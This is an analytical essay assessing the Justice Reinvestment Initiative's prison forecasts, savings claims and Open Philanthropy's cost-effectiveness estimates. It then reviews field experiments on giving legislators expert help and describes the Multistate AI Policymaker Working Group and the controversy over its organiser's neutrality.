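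Nearly three years later, *Reforming Sentencing and Corrections Policy* (Harvell, Welsh-Loveman and colleagues, 2016) covered 28 states, 24 of which had enacted reforms. These states reported $1.1 billion in savings or averted costs. Eighteen had a usable baseline forecast and at least two years of results, and in 15 of those the 2015 prison population was below the forecast.

A state can pass this test while its prison population grows. Arkansas had 9 percent more prisoners in 2015 than in the year before its law, but it passed because its baseline forecast was growth of 19 percent. Kansas, New Hampshire, Oregon and South Dakota also passed with larger prison populations. The table gives some of the figures from Harvell and colleagues, and its last row totals all 18 states.

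| | Year of law | Prisoners the year before | Forecast for 2015 without the law | Prisoners in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | 2011 | 16,176 | 19,222 | 17,684 |
| Kentucky | 2011 | 20,280 | 21,448 | 21,479 |
| Mississippi | 2014 | 22,492 | 23,230 | 18,789 |
| Missouri | 2012 | 30,833 | 30,777 | 32,330 |
| North Carolina | 2011 | 40,102 | 42,562 | 37,794 |
| South Carolina (to 2014) | 2010 | 24,734 | 27,903 | 22,315 |
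| All 18 states | | 409,150 | 430,244 | 399,642 |

Comparing prison populations with forecasts is reasonable in principle, but the result depends on how accurate the forecasts were. The 18 states together had about 30,600 fewer prisoners than forecast. About 21,100 of that difference was forecast growth that did not happen, and the other 9,500 was an actual fall in the number of prisoners.

The fall was also concentrated in four states. Mississippi, Louisiana, South Carolina and North Carolina together had 11,400 fewer prisoners, while the other 14 states had about 1,900 more in total. Part of North Carolina's fall may have come from its scheme for paying counties to hold people with misdemeanour sentences. Those people would have left the state's count but stayed in custody.

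Eleven of the 18 states also had more prisoners than the analysts had forecast under the new laws. Kentucky was forecast to have 17,794 and had 21,479. LaVigne and colleagues had reported early declines in eight states, but by 2015 three of them (Arkansas, Kentucky and New Hampshire) had more prisoners than before their laws passed.

Many people who left prison remained under supervision. The parole population grew in 12 of the 18 states that published figures. North Carolina had abolished parole in 1994 but now required supervision after every felony sentence, and the number of people under supervision after prison there rose from 4,329 to 11,762 in five years. Supervision can help people stay out of trouble, but it also gives the state more chances to send them back to prison, so whether this growth is good depends on what the supervision is like.

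### How much money the states saved

States said they had saved $1.1 billion by September 2016. The $4.6 billion was a forecast for 17 states over periods of up to eleven years, and most of those periods still had years left to run. The programme had therefore not necessarily missed its target by three-quarters.

The smaller figure is still uncertain, because only 12 states reported any savings and three account for over 80 percent of the total. South Carolina reported $491 million, twice what its analysts had forecast. Georgia reported $264 million, exactly the forecast amount, which suggests it may have assumed the forecast was right instead of calculating its actual savings. North Carolina's $165 million is easier to believe, since $123 million of it came from closing or converting prisons. Mississippi had the largest fall in prisoners of any state but had not reported any savings.

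Harvell and colleagues explain why states found this difficult. Most of the savings were avoided future costs, which freed no money in the current budget. Corrections departments also had good reason not to look for savings, because legislators might respond by cutting their budgets. In a badly overcrowded system, having fewer prisoners might only reduce crowding. Alabama's prisons were at 195 percent of capacity, so the state would have needed to cut its prison population by almost half before it could seriously consider closing a prison.

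The cost that analysts assign to each prisoner matters even more. Sabol and Baumann argue that JRI's savings estimates were generally too high because they used the average cost of a prisoner. About three-quarters of prison spending goes to fixed costs such as salaries and debt. They cite an estimate by John Pfaff, who studies the economics of prison growth, that the marginal cost (what a state saves by holding one fewer person) is about a fifth of the average.

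Pew put the average operating cost at almost $29,000 per prisoner per year. If a state saved that much for each prisoner, having 1,000 fewer would save about $29 million a year. If it saved only a fifth as much for each, the total would be about $5.8 million. States had different rules for calculating these costs. Kentucky's law told officials how to calculate average costs, while Maryland's told them to use the variable cost.

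This criticism is strongest when a prison population falls slightly and every prison stays open. It is weaker when the state would otherwise have built a new prison, because the state then avoids both building and staffing it. But whether the state would have needed that prison depends, again, on the baseline.

Even large savings in corrections would have done little for state budgets. Sabol and Baumann calculate that corrections fell from 3 percent of state spending in 2000 to 2.4 percent in 2016. Education's share fell too, and would still have fallen if states had given it every dollar they spent on corrections. LaVigne and colleagues give higher shares for corrections, between 4 and 12 percent, because they count only each state's general fund. That may be the fairer measure for a legislator trying to balance the general fund in a recession, but it overstates how much of the state's total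 spending goes to corrections.

By 2016 the states had invested about $450 million in the reforms. Sixteen of them invested some of that money when they passed their laws, before there were any savings to spend. This surprised the Urban Institute, which had expected states short of money to wait. South Carolina, which claimed the largest savings, had not reported reinvesting any of them.

### Whether the baselines were too high

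In 2013, before the Urban Institute had published either report, Austin and colleagues argued that many of JRI's baselines were out of date. Prison admissions nationwide had stopped rising in about 2006 and then started to fall. Several states still entered JRI with forecasts that assumed admissions would grow more than they just had, and the reform got the credit when that growth did not occur.

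Their main example was the Council of State Governments' claim that JRI had averted the need for over 45,000 prison beds in 11 states by 2012. Nevada, Kansas, Texas and Arizona accounted for the largest shares of that figure, but their prison populations had not fallen. Only four of the 11 states had reduced their prison populations by more than 5 percent.

Sabol and Baumann looked in the Urban Institute's assessments for any check on the forecasts, such as the same models' past accuracy. They found none, so they discounted the reported reductions. This seems right, given how far off forecasters in Arkansas could be even over six months.

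The forecasts also warrant caution because the Urban Institute got them from the providers, whose success it was measuring. The providers reviewed and commented on the 2016 report, and the Bureau of Justice Assistance, which paid for the assessment, could review and approve the Institute's activities. These arrangements made the Institute unlikely to question the accuracy of the forecasts, but they don't show that anyone changed a finding. The 2016 report says plainly that nine states had more prisoners than before their reforms, and it includes the figures on which this section's criticisms are based.

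The providers did not inflate every baseline. Louisiana's and Missouri's were almost flat, and Delaware's rose by about 1 percent. Missouri's prison population then grew by 5 percent, so its baseline was, if anything, too low.

The estimated reduction of 30,600 prisoners depends heavily on the growth forecasts for the 18 states. If their prison populations would have grown by only half as much as forecast, the reduction is about 20,000. If they would not have grown at all, it is 9,500, or 2.3 percent of the people in those states' prisons. If they would have fallen anyway, as they did in some other states, even 9,500 is too high.

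### Comparison with other states

Another way to guess what would have happened without the programme is to look at states outside it. Austin and colleagues compared the eight states that had passed the earliest justice reinvestment laws with the rest of the country. Prison populations began to fall slightly in 2009 in the other states, but not in those eight.

Four large states had made major reductions in their number of prisoners, by nearly 25 percent in New York and New Jersey, 17 percent in Michigan and 13 percent in California. Michigan had received JRI's help but dropped the bill that came out of it. New York City made fewer felony arrests and sent fewer people to prison. New Jersey's parole board released more people after litigation. California had started paying counties to keep people on probation out of prison, and then a federal court ordered the state to reduce overcrowding.

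Sabol and Baumann extended the comparison to 2016 and got a similar result. Prison populations fell a little in both groups, but faster in the states outside JRI, even when California was excluded. They also found that in 18 of the 35 JRI states, the decline had started before the state joined.

Open Philanthropy made its own comparison in 2014. Pew's forecasts for 18 reforms, which it had shared with Open Philanthropy, projected that prison populations would on average grow 11 percent over five years without reform and fall 1.7 percent with it. The actual change was close to the forecast with reform. States averaged between 0.7 and 1.8 percent fewer prisoners one to four years after reform than in the year before it. But prison populations had also stopped growing in states without Pew's help, and the reform states did slightly worse than those states after their laws passed. When Open Philanthropy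 left out New York and California, the reform states did better by 1.1 percentage points.

That is far from 11 percent, although many of the laws were too recent to have had their full effect. Open Philanthropy also plotted each state's prison population to see whether the trend changed after the reform. It saw a meaningful change in five or six states, including Hawaii, Rhode Island and South Carolina, and no noticeable change in 14. It was too early to tell in the other four.

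Pew argued, among other things, that the comparison was unfair because JRI chose states whose prison populations were rising and would have kept growing when others did not. But Open Philanthropy found that prison populations had been rising almost as fast in the states that did not get help, and Sabol and Baumann found that the states that joined in 2007 and 2008 were a mixture of fast and slow growers. JRI also chose states whose leaders were committed to reform, which probably made those states more likely than others to reduce their prison populations even without help.

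Pew's other main answer was that its work had affected the whole country. It had published research, held conferences and promoted conservative supporters of reform, and legislators everywhere had access to all of this. Pew argued that these efforts "contaminate" the comparison group, because any success they had in other states makes JRI look less effective. Its best example was California, which, with a little help from Pew, had adapted an idea from Arizona's justice reinvestment law to reward counties that sent fewer people on probation to prison. In the scheme's first year, the number of people sent to prison after losing their probation fell by nearly 6,200, about the same as the drop in the state's prison population.

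Some spillover of this kind is likely, so the comparison may understate what Pew achieved. But under this argument a fall in any state would be evidence for Pew's work, whether or not Pew had helped there, so the same argument could be made if Pew had achieved nothing. Evidence that particular states had copied particular policies would be more convincing, but California is the only case for which Pew gave much detail.

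Pew also pointed out that only Colorado had passed a comprehensive package of reforms without help from JRI, which suggests that the programme affected what legislatures passed. But Sabol and Baumann found that smaller reforms were common, with every state passing at least one law of the kind JRI promoted between 2000 and 2016. And if prison populations fell at least as fast in states without a comprehensive package, a package was not the only way to reduce them. Pew thought that changes by police, prosecutors or agencies might be easier to reverse than laws. Alaska's legislature reversed a law in three years, so the difference may not be very large.

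A better method is to compare groups within the same state. William Rhodes and colleagues tried this in an unpublished study that Sabol and Baumann describe. JRI mostly tried to keep people convicted of less serious crimes out of prison, so the researchers used prison records to compare how admissions changed after the reform for these people and for the next most serious group. Suppose admissions fell by 20 percent in the less serious group and by 15 percent in the other. The researchers would credit the reform with the extra 5 percentage points and attribute the rest to things that affected both groups, such as falling crime.

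This avoids comparing Arkansas with New York, and it needs no forecast. It could still give the wrong answer if a reform also changed admissions in the more serious group, for example because prosecutors brought heavier charges. The preliminary results covered five states, and JRI had reduced admissions in some but not others. This fits the rest of the evidence fairly well. The help probably made a real difference in a minority of states, and the average effect was much smaller than the forecasts implied.

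JRI also did little about people convicted of violent crimes. Their number in state prisons rose by 95,000 between 2000 and 2016, which was almost all of the growth in prison populations over that time.

### Missing evidence on crime

JRI promised that states could have fewer prisoners without more crime. The programme's partners chose eight measures to track in every state, including the crime rate and the share of released prisoners who reoffended within three years. Sabol and Baumann point out that the Urban Institute's 2016 report contains no data on either. In 2019 they could find no peer-reviewed research on how JRI had affected public safety.

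Harvell and colleagues cite studies of individual policies by JRI's national partners, which found that Kentucky's requirement for supervision after prison had contributed to a 30 percent fall in reoffending. Missouri let people on probation or parole shorten their supervision by following the rules, with no apparent harm to public safety. These results are encouraging, but they come from organizations that helped run the programme, and they don't show how crime changed across either state.

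Researchers could have studied how the reforms affected crime. Sabol and Baumann suggest a method that Bradley Bartos and Charis Kubrin used to study Proposition 47, a California ballot measure that reduced penalties for some thefts and drug offences. The method combines other states into a weighted average that matches the reforming state's crime rate before the change. If crime then rises more in the real state than in the average, the reform may have caused the difference. By 2017, the early JRI states had five or six years of data, enough for at least a first attempt.

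When thefts rose in Alaska, supporters of its reform had no peer-reviewed study of crime in an earlier JRI state that could have reassured people or warned legislators in time. Without such studies, it is also impossible to compare the programme's full costs and benefits. A reform that saves $5,800 per prisoner per year would still be a bad bargain if it led to many more burglaries.

### The $29 estimate

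Open Philanthropy estimated how much Pew and the federal government had spent for each year of imprisonment avoided, to see whether a grant to Pew could plausibly do as much good as a donation to GiveWell's recommended charities.

Pew's budget was private, but Open Philanthropy estimated that no more than $25 million had been spent on the policy development phase in the states since 2006. That paid for help with 29 reforms in 27 states, or about $925,000 per state. Those states held 780,000 prisoners at the peak in 2010. An 11 percent cut, the average in Pew's forecasts, would mean 85,800 fewer people in prison at any time. If the cut lasted ten years, it would prevent 858,000 years in prison, at about $29 each.

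Open Philanthropy called this a back-of-the-envelope check and warned readers not to take it literally. The calculation assumes that Pew and its partners deserve full credit for every reform and that the baselines are correct. Both assumptions are doubtful, and the officials interviewed in Arkansas and Georgia thought some kind of bill was likely without Pew.

But the help was cheap enough to be worth buying even if it usually achieved little. If the reforms cut prison populations by only 1.1 percent, in line with Open Philanthropy's comparison without New York and California, the cost rises to about $290 for each year in prison averted. If half of that cut would have happened without any help, the cost rises to about $580, which is still only a tenth of the roughly $5,800 that a state might save by holding one fewer person for a year.

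Open Philanthropy could not rule out that the help achieved nothing, in which case it would not have been worth the money. Open Philanthropy concluded that the data fitted both an 11 percent reduction and the possibility that the laws "averted little, if any, growth".

The $25 million also leaves out the large costs of phase II, in which the providers helped agencies carry out the laws, and of the national research and conferences that Pew believed had helped bring about the reforms. Dividing the whole federal total of more than $160 million by the same 858,000 years gives about $190 each. That figure is too high, because the federal money also paid for work in later years and in other states, but it shows that including the missing costs would not change the answer much. The treatment and supervision that states paid for would add more.

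### The revised estimate and the end of the grant

Open Philanthropy gave Pew's project $3 million over two years. According to Open Philanthropy's *May 2017 Update on Grant to Pew Charitable Trusts* (2017), about half of it went to Pew's national work. The other half paid for extra work in Alabama, Alaska, Maryland, Nebraska and Utah, where Pew would have worked anyway. Pew and Open Philanthropy estimated that the extra work made the reforms in those states about 10 percent more effective.

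Ten percent of a reform in each of five states adds up to half a reform. That half cost $1.5 million, so a whole reform would cost $3 million at that rate, over three times the 2014 figure. The five states were also smaller, with about 13,000 prisoners each, but Pew expected their laws to cut the prison population by 16 percent. The table compares the two sets of figures, assuming that both cuts last ten years.

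| | 2014 estimate | 2017 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per state | $925,000 | $3 million |
| Prisoners per state | 29,000 | 13,000 |
| Forecast cut | 11% | 16% |
| Years in prison averted per state | 31,900 | 20,800 |
| Cost per year averted | $29 | $144 |

Open Philanthropy published only the overall change, with the state work looking about five times less cost-effective than in the original estimate. Much of the difference comes from estimating what an extra donation would add, which should usually matter more to a donor. The original estimate used the average result of all the spending. Pew disagreed with parts of the new analysis and noted that it left out other states where the project and its partners had worked during the grant.

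Later events make the revised figure look optimistic too. Alaska repealed most of its law in 2019, three years after passing it. If the cuts in all five states had lasted only three years, the cost would have been about $480 for each year of imprisonment averted. By 2022, Nebraska had almost as many prisoners as had been forecast for 2020 without reform.

Open Philanthropy let the grant end more because its views had changed than because of the higher cost. In 2014 it was new to criminal justice and assumed that Pew's research, publications and conferences were as valuable per dollar as Pew's help to states. It later hired Chloe Cockburn to lead its criminal justice work. Largely because of her views, it came to think that Pew's national work was less cost-effective than the state work, and that other grants would achieve more. It also wanted to spend its money on changing political conditions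 over the long term, while Pew sought the reforms that were possible under existing conditions. Pew replied that its support for business, religious, conservative and crime victims' groups had helped to change those conditions.

Although Open Philanthropy had decided to stop funding Pew, it still praised the help to states, which it thought had produced impressive results, and called Pew an effective organization that other donors should consider. That help is the part of Pew's work that most resembles a service for legislators. The decision to stop funding rested heavily on one expert's judgment about activities that nobody had managed to measure.

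The grant agreement gave Pew some control over what GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied the money, could publish. They needed Pew's approval before commenting on any state or federal proposal that Pew was still trying to get passed. They had to show Pew their project updates in advance, and could publish only one substantive update in each of the two grant periods and one after the grant ended. Pew could also comment on some of their planned grants to other groups working on the same proposals.

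The approval rule had a sensible purpose, since a funder's remarks during a negotiation could have damaged a bill. Pew did not have the same right of approval over judgments of its past work, and Open Philanthropy published several unflattering ones. But the rule applied just when a legislator might have wanted an outside opinion of Pew's forecast. If any party ended the agreement early, GiveWell and Good Ventures also had to stop commenting publicly on the project.

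## Field experiments on giving legislators expert help

JRI's providers chose states whose leaders already wanted reform, so comparing those states with others can't fully separate the effect of the help from the effect of the leaders' desire for reform. A lottery among qualifying states would have solved this problem, but nobody held one. The nearest causal evidence comes from experiments in which researchers gave other kinds of expert help to legislators chosen at random. The legislators who get this help and those who don't should differ only by chance beforehand, so a large difference in what they do afterwards is probably due to the help.

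### The theory of legislative subsidy

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that outside experts and lobbyists mostly help legislators do what they already want to do. Legislators care about many issues and have too little staff time for most of them. A specialist can give them policy analysis, political intelligence such as a count of likely votes, and labour. This would explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. If lobbying worked by changing minds or by trading campaign money for votes, undecided legislators would be better targets.

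Suppose a senator's staff have 100 hours, and she assigns 20 of them to prison policy. An outside expert saves them 10 hours by writing a prison speech that she was going to give anyway. If she divides the saved time in the same proportions, only two of those hours will go to prison policy. A colleague who assigns 60 of her 100 hours to prison policy would add six. The expert's help therefore produces more work on prison policy when it goes to the colleague, who needs less persuading.

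Hall and Deardorff think real lobbying is more like a matching grant, because an expert cannot introduce a bill or bargain with other legislators, so the senator has to contribute some of her own staff's time. If the expert adds an hour of work for every hour her staff spend on prisons, each staff hour achieves twice as much, and she has a reason to move staff time from other subjects to prisons.

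The theory predicts that help will make legislators who already agree work harder, especially the most committed, and have no effect on those who are undecided or opposed. It also predicts that legislators will welcome groups that have expertise but no votes or campaign money to offer, which fits Pew well. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes change minds, but they think the conditions for it are uncommon.

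Justice reinvestment mostly fits the theory too, since the analysis did not persuade Nebraska's opponents of shorter sentences. Jay Neal's case fits less well, because the Georgia legislator said he would not have become an advocate for reform without Pew.

### Briefings on veterans' bills

Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, spent two years in the legislature of an unnamed Southern state and worked there as an intern for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of legislators. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018, Legislative Studies Quarterly) reports his main experiment, and his dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), describes it more fully. The part-time legislature had few staff, no committee on veterans' affairs and no registered lobbyists for veterans, so members had few other places to learn about veterans' bills.

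The experiment covered 16 bills and 76 of the 99 members of the lower house. Zelizer randomly assigned each legislator four of the bills for a one-on-one briefing, and left a short report on each that set out the current law, the problem, the proposed change and its cost. He briefed 74 of the 76 legislators in person. Of the possible pairs of a legislator and a bill, 304 were assigned a briefing and 912 were not.

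Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills Zelizer had picked for their briefings and 8.1 percent of the others. After adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators, he estimated the effect at 5.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 8.4. That is an increase of about 60 percent from a low starting rate, or one more cosponsor for about every 20 legislators briefed on a bill. The effect was about the same for bills that reached the floor, which legislators would have heard about anyway, so the briefings probably did more than draw attention to bills.

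One bill had a drafting error, and the briefings on it were critical. Legislators assigned to hear about the error were 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill, even though the sponsor had corrected it before the vote. This is encouraging because it suggests the information could lower support as well as raise it. But Zelizer briefed an average of only 19 legislators on each bill, and he singled this one out after the fact, so the result could easily be due to chance.

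The briefings worked best on legislators who were already likely to support the bill, which Zelizer measured by the share of the sponsor's other bills each legislator had cosponsored. Briefings made little difference among legislators with a very low share, but roughly doubled cosponsorship among those with an average share, from 5.1 to 10.7 percent. Hall and Deardorff would expect this, but the clearest evidence for it uses cosponsorship from the same session, which the briefings might have influenced. With figures from the previous session, the pattern is in the same direction but too weak to rule out chance.

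A subsidy of effort probably doesn't explain the pattern either. Signing a bill takes a legislator almost no work, so the briefings can't have saved much time. Zelizer's explanation is that the briefings reduced uncertainty, and that people trust information more when it comes from someone who thinks like them. This theory also predicts the biggest effect among like-minded legislators, and it can explain why legislators might turn away from a flawed bill.

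A year later, he and two colleagues repeated the briefings in the same legislature, this time comparing two briefers (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, *The Limits of Lobbying*, 2023). They assigned some legislators to a caucus staffer and others to a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who knew the legislature well. Both gave the same information. The 2016 ranges in the table are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

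| Who gave the briefing | Legislators assigned | Change in cosponsorship (points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caucus staffer, 2015 | 76 | +5.0 | 1.6 to 8.4 |
| Caucus staffer, 2016 | 29 | +4.0 | −2.1 to 10.1 |
| Citizen advocate, 2016 | 24 | −1.2 | −5.3 to 2.9 |

Camp and colleagues conclude that information can influence legislators, but that legislators are wary of it when it comes from a lobbyist. This is plausible, and would help explain why JRI's providers cared so much about seeming neutral. But the true effect behind the second staffer result could be zero, and the difference between the staffer and the advocate could also be due to chance.

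Three more experiments in a Northern state covered around 200 legislators each. Lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators research on education funding and asked them to tweet in support of the funding. In the first two, every legislator received research on one of two budget items, picked at random. In the third, about half received the research and the rest received no email. The research had no detectable effect, but hardly anyone tweeted in any group, so the trials are weak evidence. They also don't count against Hall and Deardorff, who would not expect help spread at random over a whole legislature to do much on average.

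Briefings may also influence legislators who don't attend them. Many legislators in the Southern state shared office suites. Combining the data from both years, Zelizer found that briefing one legislator affected an officemate nearly 80 percent as much as briefing the officemate directly, though only for bills that reached the floor. In a later article, *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow* (2019), he describes legislators as interdependent decision-makers. If he is right, a provider that convinces a working group may also influence the votes of many legislators outside it.

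### Matching researchers with congressional offices

Max Crowley, Taylor Scott and their colleagues at Pennsylvania State University tested help that was closer to JRI's, because it started with what the legislators wanted to know. *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2021) describes their trial, which involved 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers and dealt with policy on children and families.

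Offices in the treatment group first met a policy associate, who asked about their goals and the evidence they needed. The programme, which had trained researchers to work with Congress, then matched each office with a small team of them who knew the subject. Staff could ask the researchers for fact sheets, briefings, testimony or comments on a bill's wording. The control offices received only links to publicly available research. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes an earlier pilot in which ten offices made 79 requests for evidence, which suggests that congressional staff want this kind of help.

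Over the next six months, the offices in the trial introduced 405 bills on children and families, and 108 of them contained research language, such as a reference to a study or a call for one. Crowley and colleagues report that the share of offices introducing at least one such bill was 23.3 percent higher in the treatment group than in the control group. The two groups were about equally likely to introduce any bill on children and families. In a survey, the treatment offices rated research 7 percent more valuable for understanding issues than the control offices did. Their ratings of its value for deciding what a policy should contain, or for defending a position, did not differ measurably from the control group's.

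The main result is less certain than it sounds, because the article's text gives no confidence interval and does not make clear whether 23.3 percent means percentage points. About 65 percent of all the offices introduced a bill with research language. If the two groups were about equal in size and the difference was 23.3 points, the true effect could be anywhere from about 5 to 40 points. If the treatment group's rate was instead 23.3 percent higher than the control group's, the difference was only about 14 points, and chance could explain it. The team was also evaluating its own programme, as JRI's partners often did.

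The result only partly fits the theory of legislative subsidy. Offices seem to have used the help to improve bills on subjects they already cared about, as Hall and Deardorff would expect. But the theory also predicts more effort on those subjects, and there was no sign that more offices introduced bills on them. Crowley and colleagues do not report separate results for Democrats and Republicans, so we can't tell from the trial whether the help influenced people who would otherwise have resisted the research.

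The same team later tested a cheaper version on state legislators who sat on health committees. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) assigned about 3,000 legislators to receive up to 75 emails from researchers during the pandemic, and about 1,000 to receive none. The legislators assigned to receive emails produced 24 percent more social media posts about COVID-19 containing research language (95 percent confidence interval: 4 to 48 percent). That came to about 789 extra posts, or roughly one for every four legislators over 16 months. The team did not check whether the posts were accurate.

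The programme has also worked with legislators in Texas, but the evaluation of that work, *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy*, is not a randomized trial.

### Differences between the parties

Few results are broken down by party, and those that exist are mixed. *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails* (2022) describes a trial in which researchers emailed 6,509 state legislators about childhood abuse and violence. Adding economic data about the legislator's own area made Democrats more likely to open the emails but had no such effect on Republicans. Opening an email is a much smaller step than supporting a bill, but the same material clearly did not appeal equally to both parties.

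Zelizer's third experiment had a more hopeful result. A bipartisan caucus of first-term legislators discussed randomly chosen bills at its meetings. When a bill was not discussed, legislators were less likely to support it if its sponsor was from the other party, even when past votes suggested that they and the sponsor had similar views. Discussion almost removed this effect, and it raised cosponsorship most among legislators outside the sponsor's party.

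This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that help influences only legislators who already agree, unless many agree with bills from the other party without realizing it. Of the experiments, this one also most resembles a JRI working group, where people from both parties spent months on the same figures. Zelizer's expanded version, *Talking Shops* (2022), covers two such experiments. According to *Caucus Conversations Double Lawmaker Support, But Bills Rarely Change*, a summary of that article, the extra support seldom affected what happened to the bills.

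### An experiment on AI policy

In late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 U.S. state legislators. Some emails gave expert information about AI, and some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others only introduced the think tank. All invited the legislator to a webinar.

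The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks, registrations and attendance. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent, compared with the plain introduction. Emails about ethical harms drew as much engagement as emails about economic competition, and *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff 2024) adds that this was true in both parties. So both parties seem to have been interested in hearing about AI, at least in 2021.

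Legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI were more likely to respond, but so were those in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. So the legislators with the fewest experts of their own may be the hardest to reach. One possible explanation is that expert help, like a matching grant, requires the recipient to contribute, and an office with no spare staff cannot. JRI's analysts partly avoided this problem by doing most of the work themselves.

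### How far the results apply to justice reinvestment

Zelizer gave each legislator one meeting and four short reports. A JRI engagement was far bigger and could have a much larger effect, but we can't estimate the difference from these experiments. More general help, such as training, may do less. In an interview with Matt Grossmann, *Can We Make Legislators More Effective?*, the political scientist Mackenzie Dobson reports that legislators who attend training programmes are no better at advancing their bills than colleagues who don't.

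The policy issues were also easier than sentencing. Almost everyone wants to help veterans, and only one of Zelizer's 16 bills drew any votes against it. People disagree about what punishment a crime deserves, as they did in Nebraska, and a one-page report is unlikely to change that.

The best support for JRI's use of forecasts comes from *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites*, a study of what legislators know about the costs of bills. The legislators' beliefs were inaccurate and biased. When researchers gave them expert fiscal estimates, their beliefs became more accurate and their positions matched the costs more closely. Because legislators can learn from forecasts, it is more important that the forecasts are right.

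None of these researchers measured whether the laws were better. Crowley and Scott (2023), in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, note that federal bills on behavioural health that cited scientific evidence were over three times more likely to become law. But sponsors who cite research may also be better at passing bills, or have more staff. Even when both parties cite research, they may not agree on it. The Journalist's Resource describes a 2025 study in Science which found that Democratic and Republican congressional committees mostly cite different papers.

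Alaska's SB 91 would probably have scored well on a measure that counts research language, even though the evidence for its change to class C felonies had a gap.

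## The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, announced plans for a multistate group in which legislators would share expertise on AI. More than 60 legislators from over half the states started meeting that September. By October 2024 the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group had more than 200 members from at least 45 states, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. The organization that ran its meetings withdrew four months later.

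That organization was the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank funded mostly by companies. It described itself as a neutral convener that brought legislators together and ran their meetings without taking a position of its own, but its critics did not believe it was neutral.

### How the group worked

The group grew out of earlier efforts to pass state privacy laws. Maroney said the tech industry had made it clear that it disliked a patchwork of state laws. He thought that if legislators talked early enough, they could agree on concepts and definitions and still adapt their bills to their own states.

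The group was open to any state legislator, and to other state officials and legislative staff. Future of Privacy Forum's web page *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* describes open and closed sessions, which alternated. Outside experts gave presentations and joined discussions in the open sessions. The closed sessions were only for legislators and their staff, so that they could speak frankly. All sessions followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it.

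A steering committee chose the topics, and the Forum helped it find speakers. Maroney chaired the committee, which had ten legislators and one official from California's privacy agency. Three of the legislators were Republicans: Shelley Hughes of Alaska, Fiona McFarland of Florida and Giovanni Capriglione of Texas.

In December 2024, 62 legislators from 32 states signed an open letter published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Of the ten legislators on the steering committee, all but McFarland signed. The signers wanted strong privacy laws, a right for people to know when AI makes an important decision about them, and human oversight of such decisions. They promised to release draft model bills by early January and hold online sessions to gather feedback.

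This was hard to reconcile with the Forum's description of the group. The Forum said on its page that the group did not aim to advance specific proposals, though individual members might write model bills on their own initiative. The signers wrote "We are working together on legislation for 2025", then added that no member's model bill implied anyone else's endorsement. Both accounts could be literally true, but an outsider who read the letter would reasonably have concluded that the group was writing bills.

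### The bills its members introduced

Maroney was particularly worried about algorithmic discrimination, which happens when an AI system treats people worse because of characteristics such as race or age. He cited a Lehigh University study in which language models were more likely to turn down Black mortgage applicants than white applicants with identical finances. His 2024 bill on the subject failed in Connecticut but became the model for a law Colorado passed that May.

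Laws of this type cover companies that use AI as a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision", such as whom to hire or whether to approve a loan. These companies have to write a plan for managing the risks and assess each use of AI for possible discrimination. Developers have to give their customers the information they need to do this. The bills had little to do with the catastrophic risks that the most capable AI models might pose.

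Supporters of regulation also criticized the bills. Consumer groups objected that a company could escape the requirements by having a person approve the AI's output, and that the bills weakened people's right to sue. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed his state's bill despite reservations about its complexity. A task force then spent months trying to improve the law, and reported in early 2025 that its members still firmly disagreed about key terms, including "substantial factor".

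### How the Forum lost its standing

Capriglione's Texas Responsible AI Governance Act made the group much more controversial. The bill would have made developers of any size liable if they failed to take reasonable care against discrimination, and created a new regulator with the power to issue binding rules. Capriglione presented it as a model for Republican states. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the free-market Mercatus Center, thought it was the most aggressive AI regulation in the country with a serious chance of becoming law. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Texas Plows Ahead*, he wrote that the bill had come out of the Forum's working group.

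The group's best evidence that it was bipartisan was a Republican sponsor in the largest Republican state. Republicans had just won control of the federal government, and the group's critics saw his sponsorship as a sign that Colorado's approach might spread to Republican states.

*The Coming Year of AI Regulation in the States* (Ball, 2025), published on 7 January, pointed out that the sponsors of similar bills in Connecticut, Colorado, Virginia and Texas all sat on the steering committee. Later that month President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. The Forum's federal grants then became a political problem, because the Forum had advertised two of them as helping to carry out that order.

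UnHerd, an online magazine, reported that the State Department had given the Forum $1 million, and that the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy had together given it another $700,000. It also noticed that the Forum had just removed wording about President Biden's order and about promoting equity from its website. On 24 January Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked the Forum's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, on social media about its role in promoting the bills. Polonetsky answered that the Forum was a neutral facilitator, according to the R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants*.

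The criticism grew in February. Joe Lonsdale, an investor who co-founded the software company Palantir, wrote in an opinion article for Fox News (2025) that the Forum was "busy drafting state bills" and that federal agencies had committed nearly $5 million to it over three years. Ball made a more careful case in *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He listed ten states that were considering bills like Colorado's and noted that nearly every legislator on the steering committee had introduced one. He admitted that nobody could say who had led the work, but found it hard to believe that the Forum had been entirely neutral.

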